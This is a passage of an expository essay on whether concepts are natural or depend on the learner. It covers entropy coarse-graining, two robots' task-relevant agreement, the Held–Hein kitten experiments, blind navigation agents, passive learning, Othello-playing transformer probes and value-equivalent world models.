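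Her main example is entropy in physics, which Ludwig Boltzmann related to the number *W* of microscopic states compatible with what we observe:

$$S = k \ln W$$

*k* is a constant. Because positions and velocities vary continuously, *W* is infinite until someone divides the possibilities into cells and counts the cells, a step called coarse-graining. The laws of motion don't specify the cells' size, and Stakenborg concludes that the resulting description partly reflects the observer's choices.

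The size of the cells turns out to matter rather little. Suppose we halve their width in each of the 6*N* dimensions needed to describe *N* molecules. *W* is then multiplied by $2^{6N}$, and the entropy rises by

$$6Nk \ln 2$$

Entropy rises by the same amount for a hot gas and a cold one, so the difference between their entropies, which is what engineers use, stays the same.

Deciding which properties to track is less innocent. The physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed a case of this kind in *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992). Suppose a partition divides a box into two halves, each containing half a mole of argon at the same temperature and pressure. If we remove the partition, nothing seems to happen. But suppose that there are two kinds of argon, one in each half, which we couldn't tell apart. A chemist who discovers a membrane that lets through only one kind can use the mixing to do work, up to

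$$nRT \ln 2$$

which is about 1,700 joules for one mole in total at 300 degrees above absolute zero. For the chemist, mixing increases the entropy, while for everyone else it doesn't. The entropy depends on which differences a person can detect and control. Once we specify those, the 1,700 joules is a fact that anyone could check by letting the gas lift a weight.

Stakenborg also points out that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In a gas it reflects the motion of molecules, but the light in a hot oven also has a temperature and contains no molecules. This is weaker evidence for her view than it appears, because no net heat flows between air and light at the same temperature, so the two have something physical in common. The definition of a natural latent also specifies only how parts of the world are related, not what they consist of.

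Her broader argument is that physics is a patchwork of theories, each suited to a certain scale, and that they don't fit together smoothly. One of her examples, from the philosopher Robert Batterman and the physicist Michael Berry, is the bright lines of light that form on the bottom of a swimming pool, known as caustics. A theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness along these lines. A theory that treats it as waves predicts finite brightness, with fine fringes alongside. For the simplest kind of caustic, the peak brightness grows as

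$$\lambda^{-1/3}$$

where λ is the wavelength, so light with an eighth of the wavelength is twice as bright at the peak. As the wavelength shrinks towards zero the brightness grows without limit, and the wave theory never settles down to a sensible ray theory at that line. Stakenborg infers that concepts learned at one scale may not carry over to another. A network trained on simulations of quantum mechanics might learn concepts that don't match our categories of everyday objects.

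The best realist reply is that observers can choose whichever summary suits their interests, but those interests don't affect how well it predicts. For example, one could describe the gas by whether the number of molecules in the left half of the box is odd or even. This coarse-graining is well defined, but a moment later the old answer doesn't help predict anything, whereas the energy is still the same. A patchwork of theories is also compatible with a separate set of natural latents at each scale. For example, anyone who looks closely enough at a caustic on a pool floor will see fringes, and anyone who stands back will see lines.

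This reply establishes less than Wentworth wants, because it assumes that we have already decided which parts of the world to relate to each other. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the states of a cup of tea one minute apart, the temperature of the tea is a good summary. If they are a day apart, the tea has cooled to room temperature, so its starting temperature no longer matters. If they are a trillionth of a second apart, the positions of individual molecules still matter, but someone who wants to drink the tea has no use for predictions over so short an interval. The world determines which abstractions work at each scale, but the scale at which an agent lives and acts helps select the ones it uses.

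### How much two agents need to agree

Agents at different scales, or with different senses, may have to work together even if they form different concepts. In *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, Mastrogiovanni (2026) argues that they need to resolve only the disagreements that could change the outcome of their shared task.

His example has two robots preparing for a hand-off as an object moves towards them at a steady speed. Robot A represents the object by its distance and speed, while robot B represents only how many seconds are left. We can convert both representations into an estimated clock time for the hand-off:

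$$q_A = t_A + \frac{\hat d}{\hat v}, \qquad q_B = t_B + \hat\tau$$

Here $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the times at which the robots look, $\hat d$ and $\hat v$ are A's estimates of distance and speed, and $\hat\tau$ is B's estimate of the time left. Suppose A looks at second 1 and judges that the object is 8 metres away and moving at 2 metres a second, so its estimate is second 5. B looks at second 2 and judges that one second is left, so its estimate is second 3.

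Now suppose the robots compare their estimates and learn only the difference, which is 2. The pair (5, 3) has this difference, but so do (6, 4) and every other pair made by adding the same number to both estimates. The robots therefore can't tell from the difference which pair is the actual one.

This makes no difference if the robots only need to act at the same moment, because B is two seconds ahead of A in every pair and can wait two seconds. It matters a lot if they have to be there when the object arrives, and even two robots that agree perfectly could both miss the object. If the object arrives at second 5, the pair (5, 3) means that A is on time and B is two seconds early, while (6, 4) means that A is one second late and B is one second early.

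The robots need only one extra piece of information, which Mastrogiovanni calls an anchor, a measurement that ties their estimates to something in the environment. Suppose they know that the object always passes a certain post two seconds before the hand-off. If it passes the post at second 3, the hand-off must be at second 5. If A's estimate is 5, its error is 0, and subtracting the difference of 2 between the two estimates gives B's error as −2.

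His general condition is that all the possibilities the agents can't tell apart must be equivalent for the task. Near any given pair of estimates, the number of anchors they need for this is at least

$$\dim V_C - \dim(V_C \cap V_\Theta)$$

$V_C$ contains the changes that the agents' comparison can't detect, $V_\Theta$ contains the changes that don't affect the task, and "dim" counts independent directions of change. The robots' comparison can't detect one direction, in which both estimates shift together. This shift doesn't affect whether the robots act in unison, so the formula gives 1 − 1 = 0 anchors for that task. It does affect whether they meet the object, which therefore takes 1 − 0 = 1 anchor.

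The robots can succeed without knowing exactly how wrong their estimates are. Suppose each estimate has to be within half a second of the right time. If a sensor confirms that A's estimate is within 0.3 seconds of the right time, and the two estimates differ by at most 0.2 seconds, then B's must be within half a second too.

This gives the moderate transjective claim a precise form for a pair of agents, because the task determines which distinctions they must share. It also depends on objective accuracy, since the object reaches the hand-off point at second 5 whatever the robots estimate. The analysis covers two agents and one fixed task, assumes a known way to convert their representations into comparable ones, and includes no experiments. Mastrogiovanni notes that agents who share many tasks would have to preserve every distinction that matters to any of those tasks. Wentworth's general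 agents, which prepare for goals they don't yet know, would therefore have to resolve far more of their disagreements.

### Reading an AI system's concepts

To find out what an AI system represents, researchers usually describe its internal states in human terms. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, this has a good chance of working. Wentworth told AXRP that with the right mathematics we should be able to find representations of natural abstractions inside a neural network. The translation theorem also suggests which human concepts to look for. A concept that people can recover from several separate parts of the world, such as the temperature of an engine, is a better candidate than one that depends on a single hidden detail.

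The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet in this setting. A system that is much better than biologists at predicting how proteins fold doesn't share their probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't cover protein folding, though it could still cover other matters on which their predictions agree. Redundancy also fails for some things people care about, such as whether a friend's apology is sincere, because ordinary observations don't settle them. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

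Soto worries that an AI system could develop an unexpected goal during training and reshape its abstractions to suit it. Researchers could check the system's concepts repeatedly as it learns, but this might take an impractical number of checks if abstractions depended heavily on goals. Soto doubts that they depend on goals that strongly. Wentworth expects that people could understand an unfamiliar abstraction once they paid attention to it, which may be true but still requires someone to notice the abstraction.

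On Stakenborg's view, we can often read today's systems in human terms because they learn from photographs and text that people made at a human scale. She thinks this also explains why different networks come to resemble each other. If she's right, reading their concepts is worthwhile, but the methods that work on them might not work on a system trained mainly on, say, particle collisions or simulated proteins. Researchers would have to test their methods again whenever the source of the data changed.

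Mastrogiovanni's condition suggests that a complete translation may be unnecessary. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that groups tumour scans by a texture feature no doctor has a word for. If the only decision is whether to operate, the doctors need to know which groups call for surgery, and they can leave the rest of the classification untranslated. If they later use the system to choose a drug, a distinction they had safely ignored may become important.

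Agreement with the system isn't enough for the doctors either, since both may have learned from scans made by the same badly calibrated machine. A biopsy would provide an independent check because it examines the tissue itself.

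## Experiments that change what a learner can do

Researchers can also test directly how much representations depend on the learner. They keep the environment fixed, change what the learner can do or sense, and examine what it learns to represent.

A learner's actions could matter in three ways. First, action supplies data. Someone who explores a strange kitchen in the dark gets information by moving that they wouldn't get by standing still. Second, action can shape the format of what they learn. They may remember the fridge as four steps from the sink instead of as a point on a floor plan. Third, acting may be part of representing itself. Some enactivists claim that knowing where the fridge is partly consists in being ready to walk to it.

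### The kitten carousel

The kitten experiment that *The Embodied Mind* drew on comes from Richard Held and Alan Hein's *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). They raised ten pairs of kittens, most of them in complete darkness until they could walk well. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a round enclosure with striped walls. One kitten walked in a harness at one end of a bar that turned on a central post. The other sat in a small box at the opposite end, and a linkage made the box move as the first kitten moved, so both kittens saw much the same motion of the stripes.

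The active kittens came to blink at approaching objects and to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, but the passive kittens didn't. Held and Hein also used a visual cliff, the glass-covered drop that Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk used with infants. Every active kitten stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve trials, while the passive ones chose it only about half the time. The passive kittens weren't blind, since their pupils responded to light and their eyes followed moving things. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, they passed the tests too.

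*Sensorimotor Contingencies and The Sensorimotor Approach to Cognition* (2025) argues that these results cast doubt on whether animals have passive representations at all. This claim is too strong, because the tests recorded only what the kittens did. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, mention another possibility, that the passive kittens saw the drop but hadn't yet learned how to move in response.

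Held and Hein's group later gave individual kittens both kinds of experience (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020, *Rediscovering Richard Held*). Each kitten saw its surroundings with one eye while walking and with the other while being carried. It passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second. Weak legs or general timidity can't explain the difference, since both results came from the same animal.

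Walk and his colleagues later suspected that passive kittens may have done poorly because they were bored and not paying attention. They let some kittens watch toy cars race around a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Neither group could walk around, but both could tell the shallow side of a visual cliff from the deep one. Kittens that had similar light but nothing to hold their attention could not. Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that all these kittens, even those called passive, could still move their heads and eyes.

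According to Bermejo and colleagues, other laboratories had trouble repeating many of Held's results, particularly the kitten study. The claim that an animal must walk to perceive depth has therefore not held up well. There is more support for the narrower claim that an animal learns to guide a particular movement by sight when it experiences how that movement changes what it sees. Kittens that had never seen their own paws would extend them towards a surface but couldn't aim them. Adults whose goggles shifted the view sideways corrected for the shift after walking around, but not after riding in a wheelchair, even one they controlled themselves. Choosing where to go was apparently not enough, because it didn't show them how the view changes with each step.

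### Neurons that compare movement with vision

Later experiments examined the brains of mice. Attinger (2017), in *Visuomotor coupling shapes a sensorimotor circuit in mouse Cortex*, raised some mice in a virtual reality where the scene moved as they ran, and others in one where it moved independently of their running. In a normal mouse, neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly if the scene suddenly stops following the animal's movement. According to *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, mice raised without normal coupling between movement and vision lack this response and develop it only after they first experience that coupling. The same paper reports that removing a learning-related receptor from the visual cortex weakened the response and made a later visuomotor task harder to learn. Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller (2026), in *Visuomotor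 mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, looked for such responses in people.

This is better evidence about format than the kittens provide. A neuron that responds when the scene fails to follow the mouse's running compares what the mouse sees with what the mouse is doing, so a description of the neuron that left out the mouse's movements would be incomplete.

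Still, the two groups of mice also had different data. Froese and Ortiz-Garin object that disconnecting a mouse from its display both removes its control and scrambles the regularities. Running didn't predict what the disconnected mice would see, so their brains were arguably accurate in predicting nothing from it.

### Causes and components

None of this establishes the constitutive claim. Making a cake requires both flour and an oven, but only the flour is part of the cake. Similarly, if preventing an animal from moving prevents it from learning to see, movement could be part of seeing or just a cause of it.

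Finding that perception is the same without control over movement could still count against the constitutive claim. Froese and Ortiz-Garin tested for this with 35 pairs of blindfolded adults. Each partner held a device that turned the distance to an object into vibration, and both devices were mounted on a single sliding bar. One partner moved the bar while the other let a hand ride along, so both made the same movements and felt the same vibrations. They had to say which of two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, was wider. The researchers found no evidence that being in control was part of perceiving. The test is weak, however, because several participants said they had used strategies that didn't involve perceiving space.

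Bermejo and colleagues defend a constitutive role for activity. They argue that learners must be doing something, such as reaching for a cup, for anything to count as success or failure for them. This is a good reason to think that goals help determine what an animal learns, as the moderate transjective claim already says, but it doesn't show that the reaching is part of the representation. They also count shifts of attention as activity, so the kittens that watched toy cars were active in their sense. With a definition this broad, it's hard to imagine an alert learner that would count as passive, and no version of the carousel could refute the claim.

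### Agents that navigate without sight

Artificial learners allow stricter control, since researchers decide what they can sense. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained simulated robots to reach a given point in copies of real houses. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. Each robot could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It had no sight or touch and sensed only changes in its position and heading. Its network had a memory, a list of numbers that it updated at every step, but no part designed to hold a map.

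In houses they had never entered, the blind robots reached their goals 95.1 per cent of the time. The researchers also measured how direct the routes were, by averaging

$$S \times \frac{\ell}{\max(p, \ell)}$$

where *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest route and *p* is the length of the route taken. A robot that walks 16 metres when 10 would do scores 62.5 per cent.

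| Navigator | Success (%) | Route efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-following rule, told which way to turn at each wall | 100 | 46.0 |
| Blind robot | 95.1 | 62.9 |
| Robot with a depth camera, from an earlier study | 94.0 | 83.0 |

Robots without memory almost never succeeded. With memory, performance kept improving until the robots could draw on about a thousand past steps, or 89 metres of travel. A probe of the memory detected with 98 per cent accuracy whether the robot had just bumped into something, although no sensor reported collisions.

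To find out what else the memory held, Wijmans and colleagues copied it into a second blind robot and sent that robot on the same journey. The second robot was 85 per cent efficient, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first. Part of that gain came from the second robot's own training, but the copied memory still gave it a 13-point advantage over second robots that started with an empty memory. The copied memory worked equally well for the journey back. Memories from an untrained network guided along the same path were useless, so the trained robots had learned how to record a route.

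The memories also left things out. When a robot had wandered in a loop, a decoder trained to recover its past positions did much worse on the loop than on the rest of the route. This explains some of the shortcuts, because the second robot inherited the first robot's memory, which held less about the detour. Another decoder predicted a floor plan of the area near the robot's path. The predicted plan's overlap with the real one (the free space in both, divided by the free space in either) averaged 32.5 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for memories from the untrained network. So the robot's map was rough and kept more of what mattered for the journey, but it was useful only because the walls were roughly where it implied.

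Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of floor plans in the memories of robots that also had a depth camera. They suggest that sight allows easier strategies, so the robot never has to build a map. If they're right, blind and sighted robots formed different kinds of memory in the same houses and on the same task because their senses differed. But a decoder can fail for other reasons, such as a map being stored in a form it can't read.

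The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of action, because every trained robot did its own exploring. Isolating it would require a second network that learned only from records of a blind robot's journeys.

### Learning from someone else's actions

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained learners from records in this way, on a different kind of problem. The learner faced five variables, A to E, some of which affected others, and the connections changed from one episode to the next. An expert set each variable in turn to see what happened to the rest, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. For example, suppose that

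$$E = 0.5A + 2D$$

Setting A to 1 raises E by 0.5 and setting D to 1 raises it by 2, so the way to make E large is to increase D. During training, the learner only imitated records of the expert, in which D never affected E, even indirectly.

The researchers then let the learner act in systems where D did strongly affect E. It ran its own experiments, discovered the connection and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than those of simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the largest value so far. In a version with ten variables, it learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when the cue marked a combination it had never seen marked before.

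This worked only if the records contained experiments and the learner could run its own at test time. In a harder task with pictures of objects, learners did well only if they also practised predicting explanations of what each experiment had shown. A language model with 70 billion parameters could transfer the strategy from four examples to a new case, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. All the causal systems were small and had no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies in general.

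The results in a scientific paper are still experimental results for someone who only reads about them. A learner therefore doesn't have to perform the actions that produce its data, but someone does, and the records have to include the right actions.

A software version of the carousel shows how much this matters. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney had one network play video games while a second learned from the same experiences. The second network usually ended up playing much worse, although, unlike the passive kitten, it had a record of every action. Acting is useful here because a learner's own mistakes lead it to the data that would correct them. Suppose the second network predicts 10 points for jumping at a certain moment, when jumping earns nothing. If the first network never jumps there,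 the record contains nothing to correct the error. A network that played for itself would jump, score zero and revise its estimate.

Newer studies support this explanation. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compared active and passive agents on 31 tasks. The passive agents did worse, mainly because they reached situations that their records hardly covered, and a limited amount of their own experience closed most of the gap. In *RECALL* (2026), robots improved more from demonstrations that began where the robot was uncertain than from the same amount of demonstration from the usual starting positions.

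A passive learner may even do better with records from a worse performer. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) compared records for training world models. In a simple four-room simulation, random actions from random starting points gave the best results, and records of near-expert behaviour had to be much larger, because experts rarely show what the alternatives would lead to. In a harder block-pushing task, broader records also helped, but which was best depended on the test. *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) found that models trained only on expert behaviour avoided penalised areas but couldn't get out of one if they started there, while models trained on records of interactions could get out but didn't learn to stay away.

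There is weaker evidence that acting changes the format of what artificial systems learn. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) reports that embodied training made a counting network learn from less data and organize numbers more clearly than vision alone. But a network with a body also receives more information, so the comparison can't show whether the improvement came from a change in format or from the extra data. In *OnlineWM* (2026), a model of the game Minecraft trained on actively selected samples looked only slightly better than one trained on random samples, but its response to the player's actions improved more clearly. The training method selected the samples, and the model didn't need a body or goals.

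Training on passive video can even produce a representation organized around action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes Genie, a system that learns from unlabelled videos by inferring hidden "actions" that would explain how each frame leads to the next. A user can then steer the generated video with these actions, but they must still be matched to commands that a real robot can carry out. Skills learned from still pictures may also fail to transfer to tasks that require action. In *Thinking in 360°* (2025), two systems that found about 88 per cent of their targets in flat images succeeded only 2.5 and 11.6 per cent of the time when they had to turn and look around a scene. The two tasks differed in more than the need to act, so we can't attribute the whole drop to passive training.

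### Agent and environment as a unit

*Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) makes a claim close to the constitutive one for artificial agents. Reinforcement learning usually relies on the Markov assumption, that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting what happens next. When this assumption fails, most researchers try to have the agent build a better state internally. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that agents can also change their surroundings. Expert Tetris players, for instance, rotate the falling blocks on the screen even when they could do it in their heads. The paper treats agent and environment as a unit and proposes that, in addition to reward, agents need a drive towards coherence, a good fit between the two.

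In standard reinforcement learning, an agent often estimates the value of an action by multiplying features of the situation, φ, by weights, *w*, and adding up the results. Harutyunyan and colleagues regard the features as the environment's side and the weights as the agent's. They propose to make both complex numbers, which have a size and an angle. For a single feature and weight, the product is

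$$w^*\phi = |w||\phi|\,\bigl[\cos(\theta_\phi - \theta_w) + i\,\sin(\theta_\phi - \theta_w)\bigr]$$

where $w^*$ is *w* with its angle reversed, and $\theta_\phi$ and $\theta_w$ are the two angles. If the sizes are 2 and 3 and the angles differ by 60 degrees, the real part is 3 and the imaginary part about 5.2. If the angles match, the real part is 6 and the imaginary part disappears. The real part is the value that the agent pursues, and the imaginary part stands for how far agent and environment are out of step. The agent can bring them into line by changing its weights or by changing how it represents the situation.

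The paper specifies no learning algorithm and reports no experiment, so it isn't yet evidence for any of the three roles of action. Its mathematics also adds less than it seems to. The real part is the dot product we get by writing each complex number as a pair of real numbers, so a standard agent with twice as many features could compute the same value. The real part is also largest when the angles match, so maximizing value alone would already favor aligning them. Anything new would have to come from how the agent uses the imaginary part.

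Harutyunyan and colleagues apply the idea to Otto, a character invented by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the address of a museum in a notebook he always carries. Harutyunyan and colleagues say that it makes no difference to coherence whether the address is in his head or in the notebook, and that no agent-independent reality is relevant to the agent's experience. But if Otto had copied down the wrong street, he could consult the notebook without hesitation or confusion, as well coupled to it as anyone could be, and still arrive at a street with no museum.

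## What is found inside individual trained networks

An internal state of a neural network is harder to check than the address in Otto's notebook, because researchers first have to work out what the state stands for. This is easier with board games and simulated planets, where researchers know the complete state of the game or simulation at every moment and can compare it with what they find in the network's activations.

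### Reading an Othello board from a list of moves

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. Four discs start in the centre, and the players take turns adding a disc, black for one player and white for the other. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs change colour, and a disc may do so many times in a game.

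In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict legal moves from transcripts of Othello games. Each transcript was a list of symbols, and each symbol stood for one of the 60 squares where players can put a disc. The researchers did not give the network the rules, a picture of the board, or information about which squares are next to each other, such as B4 and C4.

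After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorizing games can't explain this. Black has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed from the training data all games that began with one of them, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 per cent.

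The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, got at least 20.4 per cent of squares wrong in every layer. A nonlinear probe, which is a small network with two layers, got 1.7 per cent wrong in the best layer. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear one, with errors of about 25 per cent, so it couldn't compute the board by itself from an untrained network's activations.

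To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues changed it. Suppose that the probe reads square E6 as white and the researchers want it to be black. They adjust the activation *x* in small steps:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

*L* is the probe's loss when the desired board counts as the right answer, and α is the step size. The step is repeated until the probe's output shows a black disc on E6. This works like training, except that it changes the activation instead of the weights. The rest of the network then runs as usual. In one case the paper illustrates, the next layer reversed the change, so the researchers repeated the adjustment in each later layer.

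If the altered board has *N* legal moves, we can compare them with the *N* moves the network now rates most probable, and count as errors both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The average was 2.68 errors per board when the network's internal board was left unchanged, and 0.12 when it was altered. On boards that could never arise in a legal game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned the right moves for those boards from its training games, so it must have been working them out from the altered internal board.

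Li and colleagues also trained a version of the network on championship games. They changed one square at a time in each network's internal board and measured how much less probable the predicted move became. In the network trained on random moves, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares mattered in the championship network, presumably because good players consider more than legality. Although the board and rules were the same, which squares each network used depended on whose moves it had learned to predict.

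### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same network but changed the probe labels to "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's discs. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe misclassified in its best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
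|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4 | 25.0 |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4 |

A little algebra explains the pattern. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Let *o* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Then

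$$c = o \times t$$

For example, if white is about to move (*t* = −1) and the disc belongs to the opponent (*o* = −1), the product is +1, so the disc is black. Since *t* × *t* is always 1, it is also true that *o* = *c* × *t*. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can therefore convert between colour and ownership without losing information.

A linear probe can't make this conversion, because no weighted sum of two numbers equals their product. Black discs are "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. If both are equally common, *o* averages zero for black discs and for white discs, and so does *t*. Neither number alone helps predict the colour, so the probe can only guess. On average, about 53 per cent of squares hold a disc. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would get roughly 26 per cent of squares wrong, which is close to the linear probes'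 actual error rates.

A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication. One way is

$$c = |o + t| - 1$$

which gives +1 when *o* and *t* are the same and −1 when they differ. The probe in the first study may therefore have worked out the colours itself from ownership and turn. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about the study's nonlinear probes. The more calculation a probe can do, the less its success tells us about the form in which the network holds the information.

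A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline, because much of an Othello board is easy to predict. Someone who recorded where every disc was placed, but never worked out which discs changed colour, would still get most squares right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much of the gap between such a baseline and perfect accuracy a probe closes. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe got about 99 per cent of squares right and closed 92 per cent of the gap, which implies a baseline of a little over 80 per cent. The network therefore keeps track of which discs change colour. With the labels "black" and "white", a linear probe scored 74.5 per cent and a nonlinear one 89.2 per cent. The paper concludes that the claim of a world model holds most strongly for the relative labels, "mine" and "theirs".

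The relative labels also made the network easier to control. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc by adding a single vector to the activation in each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,p_d$$

where $p_d$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they switched a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. They also found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one move to another, draw only on the moves of the player whose turn it is, while others draw only on the opponent's.

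### Representing things by their relation to an agent

"Mine" and "yours" resemble a driver's representation of a flashlight as the-flashlight-I-keep-in-the-car. Philip Agre and David Chapman developed this idea of deictic representation in the 1980s with Pengi, a program that played a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. Pengi represented a bee by its current role, such as the bee that was attacking the penguin, instead of naming each bee and recording its location. A single rule about that role then worked for every bee.

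The Othello network probably gains in the same way from representing discs by owner instead of colour. The game has two rules for legal moves if discs are described by colour, since black must trap white discs between black ones and white must trap black discs between white ones. A single rule covers both players if discs are described by owner: I must trap your discs between mine.

The relative format isn't invariant. If a black disc sits untouched for ten moves, the network's label for it switches between "mine" and "yours" ten times. Each label is still either right or wrong, depending on the disc's color and whose turn it is. An observer who describes discs as black or white can check every label with the equation for *c*.

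In the flashlight example, the driver's representation refers to the driver, but the network isn't playing for either side. It predicts the moves of both players in turn, so "mine" means "belonging to whoever moves next". The representation's format is relative to a role in the game that the network itself doesn't occupy. This is good evidence that a task can favour a relative format, but weaker evidence that a representation has to refer to the system that has it.

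*Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre's later paper with Ian Horswill, broadens the idea. It compares cats and people who share a kitchen, where the cupboards, the window sills and the spaces under the chairs have different significance for each. It also notes that agents with different senses or possible actions face different tasks even when their surroundings and goals are the same. This is the moderate transjective claim, and the Othello network fits it, since the squares significant for the network are the ones that make a move legal.

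### How much of the board does the network use?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account of the network, in which it first updates an internal board and then uses that board to find legal moves. The paper also reports that later researchers found linear board representations in transformers with only one layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

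The two-step account fits the later part of a game less well. If the network always used the complete board to find the moves, it should get the board right in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move on, the network often got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than all 64 squares. With few empty squares left, simpler clues may be enough, such as whether an empty square has opposing discs around it. But changing the internal board in these end games still changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network seems to use more than one way of finding moves at the same time.

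Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello would also use the board to learn something new. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and briefly retrained a network on a hundred game transcripts with these labels. They then had it label other transcripts, and repeated the process with a hundred sets of labels. The same moves in a different order often lead to the same board, so a network that used the board to learn the labels should give transcripts that lead to the same board the same label.

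The researchers call this test an inductive bias probe. Unlike probes that read activations, it examines what a network does after retraining. Whether the network stores colour or ownership does not affect the test, because two boards that match in one format also match in the other.

The transformer scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The second score fell to 0.458 when two different boards allowed the same legal moves. The network was more likely to confuse these boards, which required the same predictions, so it was partly sorting positions by what it had to predict in training.

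Another result from Vafa and colleagues suggests that they go too far in concluding that the networks don't use the board as a basis for learning new tasks. They retrained networks to judge which colour had more discs. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves got 95.6 per cent right, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. Who is ahead can't be worked out from the list of legal moves, so the first network had probably learned a good deal about the board beyond what determines the next move.

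The retraining test measures something different from the board alterations in the earlier studies. Those alterations show that the network uses its internal board to predict moves, but it need not draw on that board first when it is retrained for a new task. Similarly, someone who can find every item in the local supermarket may struggle to draw its floor plan.

### Models that predict only what matters for value

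Predicting legal moves requires knowing most of the board, so the Othello network could ignore little of it. An agent that pursues a reward can ignore much more. Engineers often train such an agent's world model to predict everything that will happen next. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that an agent with limited capacity does better to learn only what affects its plans.

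They state this in terms of value, which is the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards. Let *v* assign a number to every state, and let π be a policy, a rule that determines how likely the agent is to take each action. One step of planning calculates

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\,v(s')\,\right]$$

This is the immediate reward *r* plus γ times the value of the next state *s′*, averaged over the actions that π takes in state *s* and their possible results. The number γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions *v* if this calculation gives the same result with either model for every policy and function in those sets.

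Suppose a hotel robot is delivering towels, and floors 1, 2 and 3 are worth 10, 2 and 6 points to it. It presses the button of a faulty lift, which takes it to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. If we ignore γ and any immediate reward, pressing the button is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. The table compares the lift's true behaviour with two false models of it, and adds a second job, delivering post, for which the floors are worth 8, 8 and 0.

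| Model of the lift | Chance of floors 1, 2, 3 | Value for towels | Value for post |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 50%, 50%, 0% | 6 | 8 |
| False model A | 0%, 0%, 100% | 6 | 0 |
| False model B | 25%, 25%, 50% | 6 | 4 |

A robot that delivers only towels can plan equally well with any of these models, or with any other that gives floors 1 and 2 the same chance, because the values of those two floors average 6 and floor 3 is also worth 6. To deliver post as well, the robot needs a model that gives floor 3 no chance, and only the true model meets both conditions.

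Grimm and colleagues prove in general that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that if the sets of policies and functions are rich enough, only the true model can remain. This agrees with the theorem on general agents, which assumed competence at a very wide range of goals.

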